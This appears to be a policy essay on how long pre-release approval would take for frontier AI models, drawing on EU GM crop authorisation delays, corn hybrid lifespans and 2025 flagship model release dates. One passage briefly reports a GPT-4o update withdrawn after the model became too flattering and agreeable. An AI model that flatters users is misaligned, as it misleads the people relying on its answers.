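# Approval lag when frontier AI models are replaced within months

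## Approval before release, and why it takes years for GM crops in Europe

Some governments and writers have proposed that companies should need official permission before they release the most capable AI models. A common objection is that approval could take too long. In the European Union (EU), a company that wants to sell a new genetically modified (GM) crop can wait six years or more for permission, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months. If AI approval took anything like as long, officials would be ruling on models that developers had already retired. How far the comparison holds depends on what makes crop approval slow and which of those causes would also apply to AI.

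An *approval gate* is a rule that forbids releasing a product until an authority permits it. It is stricter than a duty to test a product or report on it, because the company has to wait for an answer. *Approval lag* is the time between the date a developer would have released a product and the date it may do so. This differs somewhat from the time the authority spends reviewing the application. The lag is a year shorter than the review if the company applies a year before its product is ready, and longer than the review if the company must first run extra studies for the authority.

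A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, so a model can drop out of the category once better ones appear. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, copy and run. Permission to release an open-weight model is hard to undo because the authority cannot recall the copies.

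### The procedure for a GM crop

Regulation 1829/2003 of the European Union, adopted in 2003 and amended since, keeps GM food and feed off the market until the applicant holds an authorisation. The burden of proof lies with the applicant, who must demonstrate that the product has no adverse effects on human health, animal health or the environment. An application usually covers either an *event*, meaning one particular insertion of a gene into a plant's DNA, or a *stack*, a plant that combines several events through ordinary crossing. (The EU has new rules for gene-edited plants.)

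The company files with the national authority of one member state, which informs the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that assesses food risks. The file contains the company's own studies, a method for detecting the event in food, samples, and a plan for monitoring environmental effects. EFSA first checks whether the file is complete, and its timetable starts only when it declares the application valid. *The EU's GM crop conundrum*, a 2022 article by industry staff and a paid consultant (Garcia-Alonso, Novillo and colleagues), reports that some applications needed 15 months or more to pass this check.

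From that point EFSA's panel on GM organisms has six months to deliver an opinion, though the agency need only "endeavour to respect" that limit. During the assessment, national authorities have three months to comment, and an EU reference laboratory tests the detection method. Whenever EFSA asks the applicant for more data, it stops the six-month clock "until the new data is supplied", according to an EFSA statement quoted in Food Safety Magazine's *EFSA Publishes 'Stop-the-Clock' Timelines for Regulated Product Applications* (2014).

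A single question from EFSA can stop the clock on an assessment for a long time. EFSA (2026) told companies in March 2026 that an applicant can request two extensions of its deadline if it gives reasons, and a third if the cause is outside its control. EFSA checks whether the reply is complete and may send a follow-up question. The clock restarts only from the date of the complete reply. If the company never replies, EFSA sends reminders, and the panel eventually finishes its opinion with the information it has.

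Once EFSA publishes a favourable opinion, the application goes to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The public has 30 days to comment. Within three months of receiving the opinion, the Commission must put a draft decision to a standing committee of member-state representatives. On paper, then, it takes nine months to get from a valid application to a draft decision.

The draft needs a qualified majority, which is 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population (Halford, 2018, *Legislation governing genetically modified and genome‐edited crops in Europe*). As of 2022, no GM product had reached that threshold, according to Garcia-Alonso and colleagues. When there is no qualified majority for or against, the committee delivers "no opinion", and the Commission can send the draft to an Appeal Committee, where the member states vote again under similar rules. If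 they deadlock again, the Commission has to decide alone, with no legal deadline. An authorisation lasts ten years and is renewable.

The EU approval process now mostly handles imports. A company can apply to grow a GM crop in the EU, or only to sell food and feed made from a crop grown elsewhere. For seeds, EFSA must also ask a national authority to carry out the environmental risk assessment. According to Halford, the EU had approved only two GM crops for cultivation by 2018, the insect-resistant maize MON810 and the starch potato Amflora. Amflora spent ten years in the approval process, and its maker, BASF, pulled out of European biotechnology in 2012, two years after the approval. A 2015 reform let member states opt out of cultivation, and fifteen almost immediately announced that they would. Companies have largely stopped applying to grow GM crops in the EU. The six-year figure used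 in debates about AI therefore covers the wait for import approval and excludes approval for cultivation, which is harder to get.

### How long it takes

The best-known recent averages come from industry. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues report that the risk assessment takes almost five years from submission and the Commission's part takes up to another year, for a total of almost six. The average they report for Australia, Canada, the United States and Brazil is less than two years, even where approval includes commercial cultivation.

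The European times come from EFSA's public database and were reviewed by members of CropLife Europe, the industry's trade association. The average excludes certain cases with very long delays, on the ground that the causes might lie outside the risk assessment system. It also excludes products still under assessment. Both choices probably make the European average look shorter than it is. The comparison with other countries rests on a database kept by CropLife International, but an older industry source reports longer times for those countries. AgroPages' *Increasing timelines for risk assessment of GMOs in EFSA* (2015) gave around 25 months for a complete approval in the United States, 27 in Brazil and 30 in Canada. The EU takes at least twice as long on either set of figures, but it is less certain that every other country finishes in under two years.

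Official dates for single products support the six-year figure and show how much the time can vary. A Beijing company applied for authorisation of soybean DBN-09004-6, which tolerates two herbicides, on 20 December 2019, according to the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026). EFSA published a favourable opinion on 7 July 2025. The standing committee failed to reach a majority on 12 December 2025, as did the Appeal Committee on 27 January 2026. The European Parliament then objected by 461 votes to 169, according to its *Resolution on the draft Commission implementing decision* (2026). It was Parliament's hundredth resolution against a GM import. The Commission authorised the soybean anyway on 10 March 2026. The process took six years, two months and 18 days, all but eight months of it before EFSA published its opinion.

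Another soybean was approved much faster. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1185* (2026), Bayer applied for authorisation of MON 94637, which resists certain caterpillars, on 24 January 2024 and received it on 2 June 2026, about two years and four months later. EFSA's panel adopted its opinion after 17 months, and publication took nearly four more. Any product submitted in 2024 and authorised by mid-2026 must be one of the faster ones, so this case is weak evidence about the average, but it shows that current law permits a review of that length.

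At the other end of the range, a soybean that stacks three events, MON 87705 × MON 87708 × MON 89788, took nearly ten years to authorise. Monsanto applied on 11 September 2015 and the Commission authorised it on 4 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1321* (2025). EFSA reached its conclusion in October 2024, according to ISAAA's *EU Authorizes Market Entry of GM Soybean* (2025), about nine years after Monsanto applied.

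### One cotton application, day by day

The application for cotton GHB614 × T304-40 × GHB119 × COT102 shows a problem specific to stacks. The cotton combines the four events listed in its name, which make it tolerate two kinds of herbicide and resist caterpillars. Bayer CropScience applied through Spain on 20 June 2017, for import and processing only, and transferred the application to BASF a year later. EFSA's opinion on the cotton, *Assessment of genetically modified cotton GHB614 × T304‐40 × GHB119 × COT102* (Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues, 2025), includes a dated log of the application.

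EFSA declared the application valid on 22 September 2017. Three days later it stopped work, because it assesses a stack only after assessing each event in it separately, and one of the four events, COT102, was still the subject of another application. Work resumed on 10 May 2023. EFSA sent ten requests for additional information between May 2023 and September 2025. Two of those requests each took the company more than nine months to answer in full. EFSA published its opinion on 5 December 2025, almost eight and a half years after submission.

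The log allows a rough account of those 3,090 days:

| Stage | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | 94 | 3% |
| Waiting for the assessment of COT102 | 2,053 | 66% |
| At least one request for data open | 726 | 23% |
| Nothing outstanding | 217 | 7% |

(Shares do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

The last row comes to about seven months, including the time needed to publish the opinion. EFSA came fairly close to its six-month target if one counts only the days when no request was open. This count is generous to EFSA, because its scientists may well have worked on other parts of the file while a request was open, and the log does not record whether EFSA sent each request promptly or first left the file idle.

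EFSA had already published an assessment of a stack of the other three events in 2018, so COT102 was the only new element. Assessing it first makes sense because the panel can then concentrate on whether the events affect one another when combined, but this doesn't require halting work on the stack for five and a half years. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues complain that the EU puts stacks through a full assessment, whereas a growing number of regulators elsewhere look only at plausible interactions between the events. That may change. EFSA (2026) told companies in March 2026 that its panel was preparing a new statement on how to assess stacks, due by 30 June.

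Casacuberta and colleagues concluded that the cotton was as safe as its non-GM counterpart. Part of their evidence was twelve years old by then, because the panel estimated people's exposure to the new proteins from field trials in the United States in 2013. Before the cotton could be authorised, the Commission still had to draft a decision and the member states had to vote on it.

### The Ombudsman's finding

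The Commission's part of the procedure has also caused serious delay, though mostly in an earlier period. In 2014 three trade associations, EuropaBio, COCERAL and FEFAC, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. Their complaint covered twenty applications from September 2012 to September 2014. The Commission legally had three months to submit a draft decision, but by their figures it was about 16 months late on average. They said it took another 3.5 months on average to decide after the Appeal Committee deadlocked, a step that had mostly taken under a month between 2011 and 2013.

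Some files had waited much longer. The renewal of MON863 maize was 53 months behind at the time of the complaint, although EFSA had finished its work.

The Commission admitted that it had missed the three-month deadline in these cases but denied that this automatically amounted to maladministration. It argued that applications differ in complexity and that unexpected questions come up about their scope or the scientific data. Some public comments need translation, and EFSA gets an extra month to assess them. Consultation between departments takes longer over the summer holidays. The Commission also defended its practice of holding two committee meetings, one at which EFSA presents its opinion and another for the vote. The law did not require the first meeting, but the Commission considered it essential to good administration.

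Emily O'Reilly, the Ombudsman, rejected this defence on 15 January 2016. She acknowledged that member states put the Commission in a difficult position by systematically failing to deliver an opinion, but found that the Commission still had to meet its fixed legal deadline and that the delays "were the norm rather than the exception". No fixed deadline applies to the step after the Appeal Committee, so there she relied on the general duty to act within a reasonable time. The substantive work was presumably complete by then, and she could not see why the Commission needed another 3.5 months. She found maladministration on both counts but made no recommendation, since the EU was already reviewing the decision-making rules.

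By the time of the decision, the Commission had dealt with the pending files, and the trade associations said approvals were again coming within reasonable time limits, according to FeedNavigator's *EU Ombudsman reprimands Commission over GM food and feed approval delays*. But EuropaBio soon complained, in The Parliament Magazine's *Maladministration on GMOs by the EU Commission Distorting Markets*, that three soybeans had waited nearly three months for the Commission's final signature. The Commission proposed new voting rules for the Appeal Committee in 2017 but withdrew the proposal in July 2025, after Parliament and the member states had failed to adopt it.

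### Four sources of delay, and which ones an AI gate would share

Laboratory and field testing takes up little of the recorded time, because companies do most of it before they apply. An application to import a single event must include a 90-day feeding study in rats, which the EU made a legal requirement in 2013 against EFSA's advice, according to Garcia-Alonso and colleagues. Field trials have to wait for a growing season. When a company runs studies only to satisfy the EU, the time they take is part of the approval lag, although no official timetable includes it. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues also cite an industry estimate that one EU import approval costs €11 million to €16.7 million.

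Approving AI models before release would also require testing, but the tests could be much shorter because they wouldn't depend on growing seasons or animal feeding periods. As with crops, the developer would probably do much of the work before applying, so the length of the official review would understate the delay.

**Repeated requests for data.** A snapshot from April 2024 gives an idea of how much time repeated data requests take. EFSA's panel had nineteen GM applications under assessment. Going by the percentages in Piffanelli (2024), *Update State-of-Play Risk Assessment GMO Applications*, the clock was running on only about three of them, and on none of the ten older ones. It had stopped on twelve, in some cases because of the reference laboratory's work on the detection method. The remaining four, like the cotton, were waiting for the assessment of a single event.

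The pattern is similar for novel foods, which EFSA evaluates under a different law. Protein Production Technology describes research in which the agency sent about 2.7 requests per application and companies took 130 days on average to answer each. Waiting for those answers took up 47% of the evaluation time.

EFSA's managers and industry disagree about what causes the delays. In *Update on Speed of Risk Assessment*, a presentation to EFSA's board, de Sèze and Vagenende (2026) attribute them to waiting for information from applicants. The agency has responded with training sessions, advice and clearer guidance. They report that simpler guidance for food enzymes led to fewer stops per application and faster assessments. The industry authors blame changing requirements. A study that met the guidance when the company ran it may no longer meet it when the panel reads it, and feeding studies that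 EFSA accepted for a single event have failed newer requirements when the same event was resubmitted as part of a stack. They say many of the questions concern compliance with prescribed methods and have little to do with whether the product is safe.

Both accounts can be true of the same application. The longer a review runs, the more likely standards are to change before it ends, and each change raises new questions that lengthen the review. An approval process for AI models could most easily become slow in a similar way. Methods for testing these models are young, and an authority that applied each new requirement to models already under review could keep asking for more evidence almost indefinitely. Fixing the requirements on the day of application would prevent this, but some models would then be judged by outdated tests.

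The wait for COT102 is a special case. Requiring approval for AI models would cause a similar wait only if the rules made one approval depend on another, for example if the authority could not rule on a new model until it had finished with the earlier model it was built on. Since new models come out every few months, such a rule would quickly create a queue.

There is little evidence that a **lack of staff** causes the delay. De Sèze and Vagenende describe an excessive backlog in some areas, and their targets for 2029 assume additional resources, which suggests that capacity is a constraint. But they cover every product EFSA reviews, including pesticides and food additives, and do not single out GM crops. The GM caseload itself is small. *Update from FDP Unit on GMO Applications* (Parisi, Van Haver and Federici, 2025) counts 43 new-style applications between May 2022 and March 2025. Nineteen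 were for new plant events or stacks, about one every two months, and most of the others were renewals. In the April 2024 snapshot, EFSA was waiting for something on most of its files, which also suggests that staffing is not the main bottleneck. Staffing could still contribute, because a stretched team may take longer to notice missing data and ask for them.

An authority for frontier AI would also receive few applications, because only a few companies make such models. The GM record suggests that having few applications doesn't guarantee fast approval. Whether an AI authority had enough staff would depend on its budget and on whether it could hire specialists whom the developers also want, which can't be predicted from crop law.

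**Political deadlock.** In recent cases, the lack of a majority has directly delayed each product by roughly three months, less than the attention it receives would suggest. For soybean DBN-09004-6, 88 days passed between the failed vote in the standing committee and the authorisation. For MON 94637, the gap was 95 days, counting from the vote on 27 February 2026 given in the European Parliament's *Genetically modified soybean MON 94637* (2026). Between 2012 and 2014 the delay may have been well over a year, if one accepts the complainants' figures and assumes that the Commission held back its drafts because it expected to lose the vote. O'Reilly did not go so far as to say that this was the Commission's reason.

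The deadlock has always had more to do with public debate than with EFSA's competence. In a passage O'Reilly quotes, the Commission explained that member states sometimes give scientific reasons for abstaining or voting against, but that most of their reasons reflect "the societal debate in their country". Parliament does dispute the science. It called the assessment of MON 94637 incomplete, objecting among other things that the company had measured gene expression in only one country in one year, and that statistically significant findings in the feeding studies had led to no follow-up. People who share these objections would think that even the quickest of the recent reviews should have taken longer. EFSA's director, Nikolaus Kriz, disagrees, and told a forum in November 2025, according to Food Safety Magazine, that "being slow does not automatically mean being safe".

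An AI approval process could face the same deadlock only if it required a similar vote. A national agency with the power to decide alone would not need one. But if the EU sent every model to a committee of member states, governments that disagreed about AI as deeply as they do about GM crops could stall approval.

Political distrust can also delay approval indirectly, by leading to heavier data requirements, and this is harder to design away. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues argue that the EU tightened its data requirements in 2013 partly so that sceptical governments would trust EFSA more and vote with it. Voting did not change, but applications became longer and more expensive to prepare. The new requirements came too late to explain most of the increase in EFSA's average review time, which, according to AgroPages, rose from under two years in 2006 to more than five in 2014. They took effect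 only in December 2013, and MON 94637 got through under them in 17 months. Still, there is a real incentive to demand more data in order to win political trust. An AI agency with sole power to decide would escape the votes, but politicians who distrusted its judgement could still order it to run more tests.

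## How long crops and AI models stay current

A typical corn product in the United States leaves the market in less time than the EU takes to approve a GM crop. Seed companies can live with slow approval because it covers the genetic modification, which lasts much longer than any one seed product. The usual objection to an approval gate for AI assumes that a crop stays on the market long enough to be worth a six-year wait and that an AI model doesn't. This is roughly right about models but often wrong about the seed that farmers buy.

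### The life of a corn hybrid

Farmers buy corn seed as hybrids, which companies breed by crossing parent lines and sell under individual names. *Product Life Cycles and Innovation in the US Seed Corn Industry* (Magnier, Kalaitzandonakes and Miller, 2010) measured how long hybrids sold between 1997 and 2009 stayed on the US market. It reconstructed each hybrid's yearly sales from over 260,000 answers to a market research company's annual survey of more than 5,000 corn farmers.

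Magnier and colleagues analyzed 7,941 hybrids. About a fifth were still on sale when the data ended in 2009, so their full time on the market was unknown. Treating 2009 as their final year would have made recent hybrids look short-lived, since a hybrid introduced in 2008 could have a recorded life of two years at most. The researchers therefore used survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that treats a 2008 hybrid still on sale in 2009 as having lasted at least two years.

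The estimate of average life excludes hybrids already on sale in 1997, because the survey did not show when they had first appeared. It also excludes every hybrid that appeared in only one year. Seed companies said that most of these had sold for longer, in quantities too small for the survey to catch every year, but that some had lasted only a single season. Excluding those single-season hybrids makes the average life look longer than it was.

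The fitted model is ln *T* = *βx* + *ε*, where *T* is a hybrid's time on the market, *x* is its characteristics (year of introduction, type of GM trait, acreage, company size and growing region), and *ε* is random variation. Increasing a characteristic by one unit multiplies the expected lifetime by *e* to the power *β*, so one can compare hybrids from different years that are otherwise alike.

The average life of a hybrid was a bit less than five years in 2000. Hybrids introduced in 2005–2007 lasted about 15% to 23% less than similar ones from 1998. The published range of 16% to 26% comes from reading the coefficients directly as percentages, which slightly overstates large falls. *Innovation and Technology Transfer Among Firms in the Agricultural Input Sector* (Kalaitzandonakes, Magnier and Kolympiris, 2018), which shares two authors with the earlier study, extended the data to 2012. It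 put the average at 4.5 years in 1998 and 3.5 years towards the end of the period.

Individual hybrids varied widely around these averages. Most reached their highest sales within two or three years, but a few that farmers planted widely lasted ten years or more. Hybrids from the five largest companies lasted about 18% longer than those from small companies.

Turnover sped up as companies brought out new GM traits. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues count about 1,100 new hybrids a year from 1998 to 2004 and about 1,800 a year after 2005. Magnier and colleagues think the new traits were a primary cause of the hybrids' shorter lives, but their evidence is that the two changes happened at the same time. They say they can't tell which mechanism was at work, and competition between seed companies could produce the same pattern.

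If the EU approved hybrids one at a time, a company that applied on the day it launched an average hybrid would stop selling it well before the EU made a decision. Critics predict the same problem for AI.

### Why the approval outlives the seed

The EU avoids this because it authorises the event, which breeders can then cross into one variety after another. EFSA's *Guidance Document of the Scientific Panel on Genetically Modified Organisms* (2007) confirms that crossing an approved event with non-GM plants requires no further risk assessment.

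Monsanto's insect-resistant maize MON 810 shows how long such a permission can stay useful. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 22 April 1998* (1998) cleared the way for its sale. The consent covers inbred lines and hybrids derived from the original MON 810 plant line, and the offspring of crosses with "any traditionally bred maize", so Monsanto did not have to predict in 1998 which varieties farmers would want years later.

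In September 2004 the European Commission entered 17 maize varieties derived from MON 810 in the EU's common seed catalogue, according to Times Higher Education's *Inscription of MON 810 GM maize varieties in the Common EU Catalogue* (2004). The French campaign group Inf'OGM later counted about a hundred. In 2024, 26 years after MON 810's approval, farmers still grew it on about 70,300 hectares, up from about 48,200 the year before, with nearly all of the 2024 area in Spain, according to Anses, the French food safety agency.

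The permission for MON 810 maize was due to run for ten years, and the company asked for a renewal in 2007. The Commission has never answered, and the crop stays legal in the meantime, according to Inf'OGM's *Mon810 maize and teosinte hybridisation still unmonitored*. So a slow authority can also leave an old permission in force long after its review was due. Inf'OGM also objects that in Spain the gene could spread from MON 810 to teosinte, a wild relative of maize whose presence in Europe became known after the approval.

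Each new variety still has to enter a national seed catalogue under ordinary seed law, and the Commission then has to add it to the common catalogue. A company therefore needs one slow approval for the event and a routine listing for each variety, which conventional seed also needs.

A regulator would have far more to review if it approved each hybrid rather than each new GM event or stack of events. US seed companies launched about 1,800 corn hybrids a year in the late 2000s. Between 2022 and 2025, EFSA received fewer than seven applications a year for new events and stacks across all GM crops. The figures cover different places and periods, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

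All this depends on a scientific judgement that an inserted gene will behave in much the same way in any maize variety that breeders cross it into. If the risk depended heavily on the rest of the plant's genome, regulators could infer little about the next variety from an approval for the event.

### Combinations of approved events

The EU is stricter with stacks, and requires a separate application for each combination even if it has already approved every event in it. Under the 2007 guidance, applicants were to focus on whether the inserted genes stay intact, whether the plant produces the new proteins at similar levels, and whether the events affect each other. The guidance also required at least one season of field trials.

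Many other countries treat stacks more like new varieties. The United States, Canada, China, Australia and New Zealand require no further safety assessment when a company combines events they have already approved, according to Garcia-Alonso, Alcalde and colleagues (2025) in *Challenges and opportunities in the regulatory landscape of genetically modified crops*, another industry article. They say the EU takes about as long to review a stack as a single event.

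EFSA's own record gives some support to the lighter approach. In July 2026 its panel published the statement on stacks that it had promised companies that spring, *Considerations on the risk assessment of genetically modified plants containing transformation events* (Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues, 2026). Of the 136 new applications the panel assessed between 2003 and 2025, 61 were for stacks. The panel took none of the results from the 61 comparisons between a stack and conventional plants as a sign of an unexpected interaction.

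That is good evidence that such interactions are rare in the kinds of stack companies have submitted, but it can't rule them out. If 5% of stacks had a detectable interaction, there would still be about a 1 in 23 chance of finding none in 61 stacks. Nearly all these stacks also relied on the same few traits, mostly herbicide tolerance and insect resistance. The panel therefore limited its concession, so EFSA may now waive the field trials only case by case, if every event works by producing a new protein and none of those proteins alters the plant's metabolism.

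The EU already avoids much repetition by requiring an application for a maize stack to cover every smaller combination of the same events. A stack of four events contains ten smaller combinations of two or three, so one application covers eleven products. Counting these smaller combinations, the panel's 61 stack applications covered 300 stacks.

Reassessing combinations of GM events ties approval to something that changes faster than the individual events. According to Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues, corn with two GM traits peaked at roughly 30% of US corn acreage in 2006–2007, and corn with three traits then quickly displaced it. Companies launched 30 new traits and combinations in the US between 2003 and 2007. Combinations still change more slowly than hybrids, but fast enough for a six-year review to matter.

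### How long a flagship model stays current

An AI model's *current life* is the time from its release until a newer model replaces it as the developer's best model. The table lists the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2025. A model counts as released on the day the developer first gave the public or paying customers access, even if the developer called the release a preview.

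| Developer | Model | Released in 2025 | Current life (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 27 February | 48 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April | 113 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August | 97 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 12 November | 29 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December | Still current at year's end |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 87 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August | 55 |
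| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | 56 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | Still current at year's end |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 February | 48 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 238 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | Still current at year's end |

The median time a model stayed current was about 73 days at OpenAI and 66 days at Anthropic. Google's median was 143 days, but this means little because it comes from only two models, one replaced after seven weeks and the other after eight months. Three models were still current at the end of the year, so, as with the unfinished hybrids, how long they will last is unknown. A survival analysis that included them would give the same medians, because each had been current for less time than any of its developer's replaced models.

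All three companies have since released newer flagships, so the medians describe the pace of 2025. Developers may have moved faster or slower in 2026.

Deciding which model was a company's best also takes some judgement. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 mainly for conversation and writing, and o3 for problems that need long reasoning, so arguably neither replaced the other. Leaving out o3 raises OpenAI's median to 97 days. Anthropic's Sonnet models are smaller and cheaper than its Opus models, so Sonnet 4.5 could be left out too. Claude Opus 4.1 would then have stayed current for 111 days, and Anthropic's median would be 87 days. On any of these counts, a flagship from either company typically stayed current for between two and a little over three months.

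Previews make an approval rule harder to draft. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro in preview for twelve weeks before making it generally available in June 2025. If a rule covered only general release, a model could be in wide use for much of the time before it is replaced without its developer needing permission.

### Models that stay on sale after they are replaced

These two or three months and the 3.5 years for a corn hybrid measure different things. Magnier and colleagues measured how long farmers kept buying a hybrid, whether or not its maker had released a better one. The matching figure for an AI model is how long it stays on sale, which can be much longer than the time it stays current.

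Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024 and overtook it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 108 days later, on 20 June. But it kept the older model available to software developers until 5 January 2026, about 22 months after release, or roughly half the life of a recent corn hybrid. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers in July 2025, less than five months after release.

A company that has tested its software with one model may not want to switch and repeat the tests every two months, and some people prefer the model they know. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but restored it for paying subscribers within days after users complained.

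A model can stay in use even longer. One that runs only on the developer's computers stays in use until the developer switches it off, but no one can switch off every copy of an open-weight model.

How long a model stays current matters most for judging what users lose by waiting, because a late approval deprives them of the best model available. How long it stays on sale and in use matters more for safety, because a model can still cause harm after a better one has replaced it. A review that finishes after the replacement arrives may still be useful if millions of people are using the older model.

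### What an AI permission would cover

Crop law works for short-lived seed because legislators chose a long-lasting *unit of approval*, the thing a permission covers. The equivalent for AI is much less clear.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written extensively about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sees this as one of the main obstacles to copying drug approval. In a preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he writes that drug regulators regulate the molecule even more than the company. A molecule stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so regulators can combine the experience of thousands of patients as evidence about one product. If each patient had taken a slightly different drug, the statistics would be much harder to interpret.

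AI models are less uniform. Carpenter argues that a broad definition of the regulated product would cover too many models for the authority to examine closely, so it would miss real dangers, while a narrow one would let dangerous models through without review. He gives two reasons to expect these problems. First, people can cheaply modify a model with methods such as low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and it is unclear which modified models should count as new products. Second, if models become able to produce new models themselves, the number of products could grow very quickly.

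The published version, *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), also lists the difficulty of defining the product as one way drug-style approval fits AI badly.

Carpenter considers the objection that AI testing does not need thousands of identical cases, because testers mostly probe for weaknesses, much as financial regulators stress-test banks, and a single successful attack can show that a safeguard fails. He answers that he knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a product's release, so someone would still have to work out how to base an approval decision on such tests. He suggests standardising the evaluation of a defined set of models, then adapting it to new variants and watching for new risks.

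Defining the unit of approval is difficult for AI, but drug and crop regulators also had to define theirs. Carpenter points out that the law partly creates such categories, as with the "new molecular entity" in US drug law. An AI law would have to choose a unit too, and there are at least five candidates.

The narrowest option is to approve a particular set of weights, the trained parameters of a model. This is precise because an authority can check whether the file in use is identical to the one it reviewed. But developers often retrain a model without changing its name, and they would need a new permission each time. Google released several previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025 alone. For open-weight models, every modified copy that someone shared would in principle be a new product.

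Granting permission for a named version, such as GPT-5.1, would mean fewer applications but would let some important changes through without review. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o under its existing name, then withdrew the update within days after finding that the model had become too flattering and agreeable. A permission for "GPT-4o" would have covered the faulty update unless the rules specified which changes were large enough to need a fresh review.

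A model family, such as all the GPT-5 models, looks most like an event bred into many varieties, but the likeness is limited. Breeders who cross MON 810 into a new maize carry over the same inserted gene, which is what EFSA assessed. But further training can give a model abilities that its predecessor lacked, including dangerous ones, and an authority would most want to assess those abilities. Developers also choose the names, and would have a reason to present a very different model as the next member of an approved family.

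An authority could instead approve a model together with its tools and safeguards, since the same weights can be more dangerous with access to a web browser and a computer, and less dangerous behind a filter that blocks certain requests. This approach comes closest to approving what people use, but developers change tools and filters often, so there could be more applications than sets of weights. The authority could reduce that number by following the EU's practice with stacks and letting approval of a model with its full set of tools also cover versions with fewer tools. This wouldn't work for safeguards, because removing one makes a model riskier. It also wouldn't help much with open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards themselves.

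The broadest unit of approval is the company. An authority would judge whether a developer's procedures for testing and releasing models are adequate, and would then oversee the developer continuously. The number of applications would no longer depend much on when models are released, but approval would not mean that the authority had found any particular model safe.

Applied to the thirteen flagships in the table, these choices would have led to very different workloads in 2025:

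| Unit of approval | Applications from the three developers | What would require a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | More than 13 | Any retraining |
| Version | 13 | A new named model |
| Family | 7 | A new generation |
| Model with tools and safeguards | More than 13 | Any change to the model, its tools or its filters |
| Company | 3 | A new developer |

The family count groups models by the first number in their names and treats o3 as its own family. All the figures leave out smaller models and other developers, so a real authority would receive more applications. Even so, thirteen a year is not many more than EFSA receives for new events and stacks. The choice of unit affects how often a developer has to stop and wait more than it affects the number of applications. If permission had applied to a single version, Anthropic would have needed a new one about every two months in 2025. If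 it had covered a whole family, Claude Opus 4 would have needed permission in May, and the three flagships that followed that year would have needed none, although the authority would not have tested them.

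## What happens when a review outlasts the model

In 2026 the Trump administration considered requiring developers to prove that an advanced AI model was safe before releasing it. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the idea to FDA drug approval. Critics replied that any such review would be too slow. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro wrote in May that developers often need only months to build a new model, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. The Cato Institute's *AI and Health Care* makes a similar complaint about medical software. The FDA can take up to a year to review it, and new AI models come out every few months, so the product will probably be out of date by the time it is approved.

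Some of these comparisons are unfair to an AI approval process. The aviation authority reviews a design, which the manufacturer may then build for decades. Another essay, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, contrasts AI models that "come and go in just 10-15 months" with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug, but those years start at the drug's discovery and include far more than the FDA's review. Still, the objection does not depend on such long delays, since even a four-month review would have outlasted nine of the ten flagships that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replaced in 2025.

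### How much of its current life a model loses

Let *L* be a model's current life and *T* its approval lag. If an authority holds back one model while the successor comes out on the original schedule, the held-back model keeps this share of its current life:

max(0, *L* − *T*) / *L*

The table gives the result for a current life of 120 days, and for 73 days, OpenAI's median in 2025.

| Approval lag | Share left if *L* = 120 days | Share left if *L* = 73 days |
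|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 88% | 81% |
| 30 days | 75% | 59% |
| 60 days | 50% | 18% |
| 90 days | 25% | None |
| 120 days | None | None |

This simplest form of the critics' case depends on the successor not having to wait. Under a general rule, the successor would need approval too. If the first model waits *T*₁ days and the next waits *T*₂, the first is the developer's best offering for *L* + *T*₂ − *T*₁ days, or not at all if that is below zero. When the two waits are equal, the first model is the best offering for the full *L* days.

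Uneven review times shorten a model's current life more than slow ones do. If *L* is 120 days, a model approved after 90 days keeps all of its current life if its successor's review also takes 90 days, but only half if that review takes 30. Crop approval times have been very uneven. Two soybeans, DBN-09004-6 and MON 94637, entered the EU's procedure four years apart and finished it 84 days apart. With that much variation, an AI authority would often approve a model just before approving its replacement.

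### When every developer waits equally

If every developer waits equally long, no model is obsolete when it reaches the public, because nobody can yet buy anything better. But the public's models trail the laboratories' by *T*/*L* generations, where *T* is the approval lag and *L* is the time before a model is replaced. A 30-day lag and a 120-day life put the public a quarter of a generation behind, meaning it is one model behind for a quarter of the time. A six-year lag and a four-month life put it 18 generations behind. With a six-year lag, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, would have reached the public in November 2028.

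The rule would cause a single gap in new releases, starting when it took effect and lasting as long as the lag. After that, models would arrive at the old pace if developers kept to it, but they might instead save up improvements and submit fewer, larger upgrades. Doubling *L* would halve the number of generations without bringing anything to the public sooner, so the lag in days is the better measure of what people lose.

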